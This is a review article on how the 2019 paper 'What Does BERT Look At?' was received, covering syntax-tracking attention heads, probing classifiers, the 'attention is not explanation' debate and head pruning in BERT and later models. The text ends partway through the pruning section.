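# The reception of "What Does BERT Look At?": attention heads, syntax and explanation

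## What did the 2019 paper find in BERT's attention heads?

BERT is a language model that researchers at Google published in October 2018. It is a transformer, a kind of neural network in which attention heads carry information from one word of a text to another. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 heads of BERT's standard version and reported that some of them match grammatical relations in English. In one head, for example, the object of a verb usually attends most to that verb. They published the paper in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP, an August 2019 workshop in Florence on analysing neural networks. Researchers have since cited it for the idea that a person can interpret a model's attention, and those who doubt that idea still discuss the paper.

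### BERT and its training

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of text without grammatical labels, 800 million from a collection of books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia. The training had two tasks. In the main one, the model had to predict a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) from the text on both sides. The training program replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol, replaced 10% with random tokens and left 10% unchanged, so that the model could not rely on seeing a mask wherever it had to make a prediction. In the other task, the model had to classify the second of two passages as either the real continuation of the first or a random passage from elsewhere.

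BERT's input has a special token, [CLS], at the start of the text and another, [SEP], at the end of each passage. These tokens have no content of their own, but attention heads can attend to them like any other token.

Models of this type read a whole text at once and produce a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that people use them to classify and label text, and generally not to write it. They are also small. BERT-base, the version in the 2019 paper, has about 110 million parameters, while the generative model Llama 3 has 405 billion.

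### What an attention head computes

BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each. At every layer each token has a vector of 768 numbers, which the layer revises. A head starts by turning the vector of token *i* into three shorter ones by learned linear maps: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It then compares the query of the token it is updating with the key of every token in the text, itself included. The comparison is a dot product, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$: the head multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. For a text of *n* tokens, two formulas give the rest:

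$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i1}} + \dots + e^{s_{in}}} \qquad o_i = \alpha_{i1} v_1 + \dots + \alpha_{in} v_n$$

The left-hand formula, a softmax, turns the comparisons into attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1 for each updated token. If a query's products with three keys are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The right-hand formula adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, to give the head's output for token *i*. "Token *i* attends to token *j*" means only that the weight from *i* to *j* is large.

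*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, also divides each product by the square root of the key vector's dimension before the softmax, so that large products don't stall training. Clark and colleagues leave this factor out of their formula. Each BERT layer then joins the outputs of its 12 heads, adds the result to each token's existing vector, and passes the sum through a small network.

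Vaswani and colleagues had already remarked that many heads in their translation model seemed to behave in ways related to sentence structure, but their evidence was a handful of examples in an appendix. Clark and colleagues counted how often the attention of BERT's heads matched grammatical relations, which required a standard of grammar to compare it with.

### Dependency relations

Their standard was dependency grammar, which describes a sentence entirely by labelled links between pairs of words. Each word except one depends on exactly one other word, its parent, and the exception is the root of the sentence, usually the main verb. (Linguists call the parent the "head", which has nothing to do with attention heads.) Jurafsky and Martin use the sentence "I prefer the morning flight through Denver". With the labels that de Marneffe and Manning (2008), in *Stanford typed dependencies manual*,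 define, and that the BERT paper uses, its links are these:

| Word | Parent | Relation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | prefer | subject | nsubj |
| the | flight | determiner | det |
| morning | flight | noun modifier | nn |
| flight | prefer | direct object | dobj |
| through | flight | prepositional modifier | prep |
| Denver | through | object of a preposition | pobj |

*Prefer* is the root. The choice of annotation scheme has some effect on the score an attention head can get. In the newer Universal Dependencies scheme, for instance, *Denver* depends directly on *flight*, and *through* depends on *Denver*.

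### How the paper scored a head

Clark and colleagues ran BERT over Wall Street Journal sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed text, and saved every head's attention weights. Grammar links whole words, but BERT splits roughly 8% of words into pieces, so they first had to convert the weights between pieces into weights between words. They summed the attention to a split word's pieces and averaged the attention from them, so that the weights from each word still sum to 1.

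Next, for each word, they took the other word that received the largest weight as the head's "prediction". They ignored [CLS] and [SEP], which they report makes little difference for most heads. This procedure involves no training. For direct objects, a head is correct if the largest weight from *flight* falls on *prefer*, but not if it falls on *morning*. They scored each head in both directions, from dependent to parent and from parent to dependent. In nearly all the best results, the dependent attends to its parent. They think this is because a word has one parent but may have many dependents. The exception is objects of prepositions, where the preposition attends to its object.

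A high score can still be trivial, because English word order is so regular. For each relation, Clark and colleagues therefore found the single fixed distance that is correct most often. For direct objects this distance is −2, meaning that the parent is most often two places to the left, as in "canceled the flight". This rule fails in the Denver sentence, where the word two places to the left of *flight* is *the*. The paper's fixed distances also fail there for the determiner and the object of the preposition, but they succeed for the other three links.

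| Relation | Best head (layer-number) | Accuracy, % | Fixed-offset baseline, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Object of a preposition | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Prepositional modifier | 7-4 | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| Noun modifier | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Verb particle ("shut *down*") | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |

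A head's margin over a simple positional baseline matters more than its accuracy. The highest accuracy, 99.1% for verb particles, is not very impressive, since choosing the word just before the particle is right 91.4% of the time. The 86.8% for direct objects is much more impressive, because objects stand at varying distances from their verbs and head 8-10 more than doubles the score from choosing the word at the best fixed distance. For noun modifiers, there is practically no gain over the baseline.

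For possessives such as "Bill's clothes", head 7-6 scores 80.5% against a baseline of 47.7%. This score counts attention from the *'s* as correct, although the treebank marks the noun before it as the dependent. Clark and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign that BERT learned the behaviour from training on raw text rather than by copying a human design.

### What picking the best of 144 heads does to a score

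Each accuracy in the table belongs to the best head for that relation, out of 144 heads and two directions, so it doesn't describe a typical head or BERT as a whole. Choosing the highest of many scores also inflates the result. If 144 unrelated heads all had a true accuracy of 70% and the test held 1,000 cases, chance would typically move each score by about 1.4 points, and the highest score would be nearly 4 points too high. A larger test would shrink this effect. Chance could easily explain the 0.2-point margin on noun modifiers, but it could not plausibly explain the 46.8-point margin on direct objects.

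Later the same year, in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure on BERT-large, which has 384 heads, using a different treebank and ignoring the direction of the link. The best head for direct objects reached 86.4%, against 40.5% for guessing the word at a fixed distance. When they repeated the test on a BERT-large with random weights, the best head reached 12.9% for direct objects, and the best scores across all the relations they list were between 11% and 22%, so picking the best of many heads yields very little accuracy by itself.

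Random weights are a weak comparison, though, because an untrained network has no heads with regular attention patterns to select from. A trained BERT has several that attend mostly to a neighbouring word. A head that always attended to the next word would match the fixed-distance baseline exactly wherever the best distance is one place to the right, as it is for determiners, subjects and noun modifiers. The best of 144 trained heads should therefore score about as well as the baseline on such relations even if no grammar is involved. Only the margin above the baseline is evidence of something more, and it exceeds 40 points for determiners, direct objects and objects of prepositions.

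### Coreference, neighbouring words and layers

Clark and colleagues also tested the heads on coreference, the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Maria" and a later "she". This is usually harder than parsing because the two expressions can be far apart. For each expression in the CoNLL-2012 dataset with an antecedent (an earlier expression that refers to the same thing), they checked whether its main word attended most to the main word of a correct antecedent. In head 5-4, this happened 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest other expression is right 27% of the time, and choosing the nearest one with the same main word is right 52% of the time. A rule-based system that first looks for a full match of the wording, then a match of the main word, then agreement in number, gender and person, reaches 69%.

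The head comes closest to the rules on ordinary noun phrases, with 58% against 60%, and trails by more on pronouns, with 64% against 70%. Clark and colleagues suggest that it can match synonyms, which rules based on wording cannot do. The result is striking because nobody trained the head on coreference, but the test is easier than the full task. The documents stop at 128 tokens, which removes the most distant antecedents, and the test doesn't require the head to determine whether an expression has an antecedent. A neural system built for coreference scored 83% on full-length documents, though Clark and colleagues call that figure only roughly comparable.

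The patterns in the other heads were mostly simpler. On average, across 1,000 Wikipedia passages, four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention widely, with no word getting more than about a tenth, so their output was close to an average of the whole passage. In the middle layers, a large share of all attention went to [SEP].

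The authors also measured how much each pair of heads differed in their attention weights, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. Heads in the same layer tended to be similar. The authors found this somewhat surprising because earlier work on translation had found that pushing heads to behave differently improves a transformer. They suggest one possible cause of the redundancy is that BERT's training randomly sets some attention weights to zero, which may favour having spare heads.

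### The paper's limits, and a sentence that outlived them

Individual heads do poorly on grammar as a whole. The best head across all relations, 7-6, links 34.5% of words to the correct parent (a measure known as UAS), compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Clark and colleagues do not claim that individual heads capture dependency structure as a whole, and they say that on many relations the heads only slightly beat the baseline. Their table lists the ten most common relations plus a few on which heads do well, so it overrepresents the successes. They studied only English. To measure how much syntax the heads capture together, they trained a separate small model on the attention weights of all the heads at once.

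Later readers often overlooked these limits and remembered a sentence from the introduction. Clark and colleagues wrote that attention is naturally interpretable because an attention weight "has a clear meaning", which is how much one word counts when the model computes the next representation of another. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies of BERT, quoted the sentence to explain why attention was a popular tool for interpretation, and added that researchers were disputing the idea.

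The sentence is correct as a description of the formula, since the attention weight is the number that multiplies a value vector. But a reader can interpret it as making at least three different claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that attention in some heads follows a syntactic pattern. In head 8-10, for example, direct objects give their largest attention weight to their verb far more often than word order alone would produce. Comparing the weights with a treebank is enough to establish such a pattern, and "What Does BERT Look At?" does this for several relations.

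A stronger claim is that BERT uses the pattern, so that its predictions would change if head 8-10 stopped linking objects to verbs. Attention weights alone cannot show this. A large weight on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing, and the rest of the network may not use what the head adds or may get the same information elsewhere. Rogers and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work on BERT that observing a pattern does not reveal how the model uses it. The natural test is to interfere with the head and see how the output changes, but Clark and colleagues did not do this with their syntactic heads.

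Clark and colleagues wrote that they were studying what BERT had learned, not the reasons for its predictions. They did not make the strongest claim about attention weights, which is that the weights explain an output, so that BERT filled a particular blank with a particular word *because* of the words that received the most attention. A head could matter on average and still have little to do with a particular prediction. Also, from the second layer on, the vector at a word's position already contains information from other words, so a large weight on *prefer* in layer 8 need not mean that the word *prefer* itself was responsible for the output.

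## Do the attention patterns show that BERT learned syntax?

A sentence's syntax is the whole tree of links between its words, but each of BERT's specialised heads matches only one or a few kinds of link. To look for the whole tree, researchers used probing classifiers, or probes, which are small models trained to predict a property, such as a word's parent in the tree, from the internal values of a larger model that stays unchanged. In 2019 Christopher Manning co-wrote two papers that did this with BERT. One used BERT's vectors as the probe's input, and the other, "What Does BERT Look At?", used its attention weights.

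### Parse trees in BERT's vectors

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked whether distances between BERT's word vectors match distances in the parse tree. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "I prefer the flight", *I* and *flight* both link to *prefer*, and *the* links to *flight*, so *I* is one link from *prefer*, two from *flight* and three from *the*.

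Their probe is a single matrix *B*, which turns each word's vector *h* into a new vector *Bh*. The squared distance between two words is then

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

Training adjusts *B* so that, over all pairs of words in a set of parsed sentences, this number is as close as possible to the number of links between the two words.

Hewitt and Manning report that squared distances worked better than plain ones, and a small example shows why they suit trees. Suppose *B* maps *I* to the point (0,0,0), *prefer* to (1,0,0), *flight* to (1,1,0) and *the* to (1,1,1). Each link in the tree is at right angles to the others, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between any two words equals the number of links between them.

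Real predictions are approximate, so Hewitt and Manning get a tree from them by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. If the probe predicts 0.8 for *the* and *flight*, 0.9 for *I* and *prefer*, 1.2 for *prefer* and *flight*, and more for every other pair, the spanning tree consists of those three links, and all are correct. If the prediction for the neighbours *prefer* and *the* fell to 1.1, a link between them would replace the one between *prefer* and *flight*, and only two of the three links would be correct. The UUAS is the percentage of links that are correct, ignoring their direction.

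On Penn Treebank sentences, the probe reached a UUAS of 79.8% with the seventh layer of BERT-base and 82.5% with the best layer of BERT-large. Linking every word to its neighbour gives 48.9%. Because the probe is trained on parsed text, it could learn grammar itself instead of finding it in BERT. To test this, Hewitt and Manning trained the same probe on fixed word vectors passed through a network with random weights, and the probe reached only 59.8%. They also found that *B* needs to keep no more than 64 to 128 dimensions of the vectors, which have 768 in BERT-base. A second matrix, trained to match each word's depth in the tree, identified the root of the sentence 88% of the time.

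### A probe over all 144 heads

Clark and colleagues built a similar test for attention. For a word *j* and a possible parent *i*, their simpler probe adds up the attention weights between the two words in both directions, after multiplying each by a learned number:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} \left(w_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ji}\right)\right)$$

The numbers $w_k$ and $u_k$ set how much head *k* counts in each direction, and there are only 288 of them. They are the same for every pair of words, which limits the probe because a head that links determiners to nouns helps little in finding a verb's object. A richer version computes them from the GloVe vectors of the two words. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, regardless of the sentence. For *the* and *cat*, this probe can rely mostly on the determiner head, 8-11.

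| Input to the probe | Words with the correct parent (UAS), % |
|---|---|
| None: always choose the next word | 26 |
| Attention from a BERT with random weights, plus GloVe | 30 |
| GloVe plus the distance between the words | 58 |
| BERT's attention | 61 |
| BERT's attention plus GloVe | 77 |

The most useful comparison is between the probe that combines BERT's attention with word vectors, which scores 77%, and the one that uses only word vectors and distance, which scores 58%. BERT's attention therefore adds substantially to the information in the words and their positions. The 30% for a randomly initialized BERT is a less informative baseline because this probe uses word vectors only to rescale attention weights. If those weights carry little information, the probe can make little use of the words either.

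Clark and colleagues also compared their 77% with the structural probe's 80% and inferred that BERT's vectors contain little more syntactic information than its attention. They warned that the scores are not directly comparable, because the structural probe reads one layer, ignores the direction of links and learns distances between words instead of each word's parent. Ignoring direction makes its task easier, but reading one layer, rather than all 12 as the attention probe does, makes it harder.

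The inference is weak for other reasons too. Attention alone scores 61%, and GloVe adds the other 16 of the 77 points. A probe's score is also a lower limit on the information in its input, and Hewitt and Manning thought that a deep network would almost certainly parse better from the same vectors. Each head computes its attention weights from the vectors, so any syntax in the weights must already be in the vectors in some form. The two scores don't show how much more the vectors contain.

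The combined probe did support the idea that syntactic information is spread across heads. According to *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, a 2020 survey, Limisiewicz and colleagues extracted labelled trees from averaged BERT heads with an unlabelled attachment score (UAS) of 52%. They found that information about one relation is often spread across several heads, and that other heads duplicate each other.

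### Made-up words and implausible sentences

Both probes learned from ordinary text, in which much of the grammar can be inferred from the meanings of the words. Given only the words *chef*, *soup* and *cooked*, most people could guess that *chef* is the subject and *soup* the object. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), Hall Maudslay and Cotterell removed these clues by replacing words with made-up ones that had suitable endings. For instance, "I enjoyed your presentations very much" became "I povicated your briticists very much", which has the same parse tree.

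They trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on the nonsense versions, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa (BERT trained for longer on more data) and GPT-2 (a model that predicts the next word). One probe, a variant of the structural probe, was trained directly to predict the correct spanning tree. Its UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points, although BERT still led a baseline of fixed word vectors and positions by 20.4 points. They scored the structural probe by the correlation between predicted and true tree distances. On this measure, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2 did slightly worse than linking each word to its neighbour.

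Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that researchers should not cite such probes as evidence that BERT encodes syntax, but they did not conclude that BERT lacks it. A probe that has learned to use meaning may fail on nonsense sentences even if BERT encodes their syntax, and they had too few made-up words to train a probe on such sentences as well as test it.

The objection clearly applies to the 77% for attention plus GloVe, since GloVe vectors reflect word meaning. It also applies to the 61% for attention alone, and to the accuracies of single heads, unless the heads respond to grammar and not to meaning. McGee, Zhang and Blank (2026), in *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do in BERT, GPT-2 and the larger Llama 2. They repeated the 2019 search, with small changes, and found specialised heads in all three models. In BERT, the best head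 for direct objects was apparently 8-10 again, with nearly the same score as in 2019.

McGee and colleagues then wrote 50 pairs of sentences for each relation, such as "The guide showed the visitor a sculpture" and "The guide showed the sculpture a visitor". The grammar is the same, but the second sentence is implausible. In BERT, the specialised head gave significantly less attention to the correct link in the implausible sentences for four of the six relations. For direct objects, a weight of 0.5 in an implausible sentence would correspond to about 0.63 in a plausible one, and for objects of prepositions to about 0.91. The effects remained when they controlled for how often the two words occur together. In "The window by the artist painted a landscape", some attention also shifted to *artist*, which is a plausible subject but not the grammatical one.

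So these heads respond to a mixture of grammar and plausibility. Their match with the treebank still holds, but the label "syntactic head" is less precise than it sounds, and accuracies measured on newspaper text, where nearly every sentence is plausible, may overstate how well the heads track grammar.

### Whole trees from single heads, and two verdicts from 2020

Htut and colleagues, who had confirmed the specialised heads in BERT-large, also tried to read a complete tree from each head. They treated attention weights as the strengths of possible links and computed the spanning tree with the greatest total weight, giving the procedure the correct root from the treebank. Even with this help, the best heads were only slightly better than linking every word to the next. The results also depended heavily on the method. RoBERTa did worst of the trained models when they took the largest weight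 for each word, but best when they built trees. Htut and colleagues concluded that direct analysis of attention weights may not reveal much of the syntax that other tests find in BERT.

Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) were more positive in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*. They extracted full trees from single heads of a multilingual BERT with above-baseline accuracy across 18 languages, and found that the same heads often tracked the same relation in different languages. The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions do, since most of the trained models that Htut and colleagues tested also beat the baseline, though by a small margin.

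Two overviews published in 2020 reached different conclusions. Everyone who co-wrote Manning's two 2019 papers contributed to *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision* (Manning, Clark and colleagues, 2020), which draws on both attention and probes. They wrote that BERT's encoding of a sentence includes "to a large extent" the information in linguists' parse trees, and suggested that many tasks may no longer need large hand-labelled treebanks. O'Connor (2023) reproduces the passage in *Neural Language Models and BERT*, a set of slides for a university course, and tells students that BERT learns useful linguistic structure by itself, citing the primer by Rogers and colleagues.

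That primer's conclusions are more reserved, especially about attention. Rogers and colleagues wrote that "syntactic structure is not directly encoded in self-attention weights", but that researchers can recover it from BERT's vectors, as Hewitt and Manning did. Their evidence for the first claim was mainly that Htut and colleagues failed to extract full trees from individual heads. That result doesn't show that the heads together lack the tree, and the 61% from the combined probe suggests that they hold a good part of it, so the claim depends heavily on the word "directly".

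They did credit the 2019 paper for its coreference head, writing that a head that resolves coreference about as well as a rule-based system "would seem to require quite a lot of syntactic knowledge". Whether an attention weight "has a clear meaning" is disputed, and they added that the patterns in single heads do not give the full picture in a network with many layers, where further nonlinear steps follow attention. They also warned against treating pictures of attention as definitive evidence, because researchers often pick the examples by hand.

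The primer also questioned whether BERT uses what it knows about syntax. In experiments by Ettinger (2019), BERT's predictions did not change when the input's words were shuffled or its subjects and objects were removed. Rogers and colleagues reasoned that either BERT's knowledge of syntax is incomplete or BERT doesn't need it for its tasks. They thought the second explanation more likely, since extra training on parsing makes little difference to BERT's performance on other tasks.

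### Blocking syntactic attention during training

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested whether BERT needs syntactic heads to acquire grammar. They trained models the size of BERT-base from scratch and tracked a score based on the 2019 method. To compute it, they chose the best head for each relation, then counted how many words overall got the correct parent. The score jumped within a short period, around 20,000 to 30,000 training steps, while the model's prediction error fell steeply. Soon afterwards the models improved on BLiMP, a set of 67 grammar tests on which guessing would score 50%. In these tests a model should prefer, for example, "These patients do respect themselves" to "These patients do respect himself".

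Since this order of events could be a coincidence, Chen and colleagues intervened by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{linked}} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight that any head gives from one linked word to the other, summed over the two directions. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses such attention by penalizing it, and a negative $\lambda$ promotes it. The table gives averages over three runs.

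| Syntactic attention | Error at 100,000 steps | BLiMP, % | Error at 300,000 steps | BLiMP, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 74 | 1.55 | 75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67 | 1.76 | 62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75 | 1.55 | 76 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74 | 2.17 | 77 |

Models with suppressed syntactic attention never made the jump in grammatical ability. Interfering with training does not always do this much harm, since the models with promoted attention had a larger prediction error and still kept normal grammar scores. The damage from suppression was also fairly specific to grammar. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the suppressed models scored 73% at 300,000 steps and normal ones 74%, which fits the suggestion in the primer that many tasks may require little syntax.

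This is the best evidence that the patterns from the 2019 paper matter to how BERT works, though it does not isolate the effect of the specialised heads. The penalty discourages strong attention between linked words wherever it occurs, so it may also have blocked other information that usually passes between them. Chen and colleagues accept that a closely related structure could be responsible instead of syntactic attention itself.

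More syntactic attention isn't always better, either. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps slightly reduced the error at 100,000 steps, but the advantage had disappeared by 300,000. Chen and colleagues think syntactic attention is a simple strategy that competes early in training with another useful one, probably the use of more distant context. When they prolonged the suppression, the models could no longer make the jump.

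They also compared 25 BERT models that differ only in their random starting point, and found no correlation between the syntactic-attention score and either BLiMP accuracy or prediction error. This result is compatible with the suppression experiment if a model needs some syntactic attention to acquire grammar but gains nothing from having more. In that case, a high score for a model's heads is little evidence of how good its grammar is.

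### Tests on later models

Research on newer models has found a similar gap between internal structure and behaviour. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025), which Manning also co-wrote, examined 32 openly available models and found that how accurately a probe could extract syntax from a model did not predict how well the model did on tests of particular grammatical phenomena. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that structural probes are themselves biased. They tend to link nearby words and represent deeply nested structures poorly, although they still recover syntactic links far more accurately than a baseline based on word order.

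The most direct test of attention heads so far is on GPT-2. Earlier work had identified four heads in GPT-2 small in which verbs attend to their subjects. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, gave the model openings such as "The woman by the window is" and compared the probabilities of *amused*, which suits the woman, and *dusty*, which suits the window. They scaled the result so that 1 means the model behaves as if the sentence had mentioned only the woman, and 0 as if only the window.

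GPT-2 normally scored 0.94 on average. Timkey and Linzen then forced all four heads to attend from the verb only to the wrong noun. If the model relied on these heads to identify the subject, the score should have dropped below 0.5, but it dropped only to 0.72. On this measure, the effect was not significantly larger than that of redirecting random sets of four other heads. It was larger on a second measure, which uses the probabilities of all possible next words.

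The experiment covers one small model, one relation and 48 sentences, so it cannot show that syntactic heads are generally unused. Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may also reach the verb by other routes. They also consider that the heads may have helped the model learn grammar early in training but now have little or no function, which would reconcile their result with that of Chen and colleagues. They could not check this on GPT-2 because no copies saved partway through its training are publicly available.

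## Does the model rely on what its attention weights show?

The argument over what experiments like Timkey and Linzen's mean is older than the BERT paper. In February 2019, four months before that paper appeared, Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* questioned the common practice of highlighting the words with the largest attention weights as the reason for a model's answer.

### Attention weights in recurrent networks

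Jain and Wallace mainly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector for each position. A single attention layer then computes a weighted sum of these vectors, and a final layer uses that sum to make the prediction. Each text therefore has one set of attention weights, right before the output, while BERT has 144 attention patterns across 12 layers.

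Jain and Wallace reasoned that if these weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance. They used two such measures, the gradient (how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input) and how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

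Tau between attention and gradients averaged about 0.4 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, but only about 0.1 on posts from 20 Newsgroups, which the model had to sort into hockey and baseball. It rose to between 0.65 and 0.69 on the two tasks with a simpler network that processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM causes the mismatch, because its vector at one position can reflect every word in the text. A large weight on a position then need not mean that the word there matters, and the same is true in BERT after its first layer.

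Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth and that irrelevant words may add noise to Kendall's tau. But that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and the effects of deleting words, which was generally much higher than the agreement of either with attention.

They also tested whether different weights would have led to a different prediction. Keeping the rest of the network fixed, they first shuffled the weights at random, which often barely changed the output. Then they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised *waste*, but the search found weights that emphasised *was* and gave practically the same prediction. There were exceptions, such as when the model had classified a hospital patient as diabetic.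 Changing the weights then usually did change the output, probably because a few words in the record are nearly decisive.

### The reply, and what it conceded

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (August 2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that attention weights cannot be separated from the model that computes them. Training adjusts the attention layer together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide *an* explanation without it being the only one. Film reviews in one of the datasets average 179 words, and a yes-or-no classifier condenses the vectors for those words into a single number, so it is not surprising that many weightings give the same result.

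They then checked whether the tasks needed attention by training models whose attention weights were always equal. The first two columns of figures in the table compare the F1 scores of these models with those of normal ones. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

| Task | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Word-by-word model, BiLSTM's weights | Word-by-word model, equal weights | Word-by-word model, adversary's weights |
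|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.592 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.700 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.932 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.404 | 0.503 |

Learned attention adds almost nothing to performance on the two news tasks, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped them as test cases. Jain and Wallace's lowest correlation is also less informative for this reason, because it comes from one of those tasks, 20 Newsgroups.

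To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models, which they called adversaries, to imitate a normal model's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

$$\text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \cdot \text{difference in attention weights}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ pushes the weights further apart. They succeeded on all four remaining tasks, although the weights differed less than those that Jain and Wallace had found text by text.

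The last three columns show a further test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a small network that processes each word separately and combines the results using weights taken from another model. On SST, it scored 0.824 with the normal BiLSTM's weights. With the adversary's weights it scored 0.592, far worse than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that normal training teaches attention something about which words matter. On Anemia, however, the adversary's weights worked just as well.

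This test shows that the normal weights tend to fall on words that are informative by themselves, but not that the BiLSTM based its predictions on those words. The SST adversary classified sentences nearly as well as the normal model (0.815), yet its weights were a very poor guide to the informative words, so anyone who read its attention as an explanation would have been misled. Its recurrent layers had presumably carried the information from those words to the positions that received the weight.

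Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing, and they conceded that their own adversarial models should worry researchers who look to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". Much of the remaining disagreement was about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that a plausible account of a prediction can be useful even if it is not faithful, whereas Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful one.

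### Clark's answer

Clark and colleagues replied to Jain and Wallace in their related work section. They wanted to know what a model has learned, not why it makes a prediction, so they considered it an important finding if a head learns a syntactic relation, even if the model doesn't always use that head on a later task.

This is a good defence of their main result. Head 8-10 usually links direct objects to their verbs whether or not any prediction depends on it, and Jain and Wallace's experiments do not address that. But the defence does not cover Clark and colleagues' suggestion, in the introduction, that syntax-aware attention may be one reason for BERT's success. That is a claim about what the model uses, and they had no experiment to support it.

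Neither Jain and Wallace nor Wiegreffe and Pinter experimented on BERT or any other transformer, so their results don't establish how faithful BERT's attention is. Changing one head's weights in BERT is a much smaller intervention than changing the only attention layer in a BiLSTM, because 143 other heads keep working and each layer passes on the vectors it received.

### The debate since 2024

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, thought that neither side had a solid theoretical basis. They analysed a single-layer transformer, which was simple enough for them to derive exact formulas for several kinds of explanation. An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word counted for or against the model's prediction. Some other methods can show this, such as LIME, which removes words at random and fits a simple model to the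 resulting changes in the output. In one of their examples, attention ranked *popular* as the most important word in a text, while the five other methods they tried did not. They concluded that gradients and methods like LIME give more useful explanations than attention weights, although these methods also have faults.

One of those faults affects the 2019 exchange. Lopardo and colleagues describe studies in which Neely and colleagues found that explanation methods often disagree with each other, including on a small version of BERT. Neely and colleagues argued that agreement between methods is a poor test unless someone knows the right answer. If they are right, the weak correlations that both sides accepted in 2019 are weaker evidence against attention than they seemed. The finding that very different attention can produce the same behaviour has held up better. According to Lopardo and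 colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2024) showed that transformers trained to process nested brackets can be highly accurate even when the attention pattern in one layer is nearly random.

The same review overstates the BERT paper's claims. It cites the paper for the view that BERT's attention can reliably explain tasks such as part-of-speech tagging. Clark and colleagues tested parsing and coreference, not tagging, and said they were not explaining predictions.

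### Switching heads off

Pruning tests a model's reliance on its heads more directly. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from trained transformers by replacing their outputs with zeros, without retraining. Omer Levy also co-wrote *What Does BERT Look At?*

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" tested an English–French translation model with 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. When the heads were removed one at a time, only 8 removals significantly changed the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, and four of those raised it. At the study's significance threshold of 1%, chance alone would produce about one such result in 96 tests.

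To remove many heads together, they ranked them by an importance score:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

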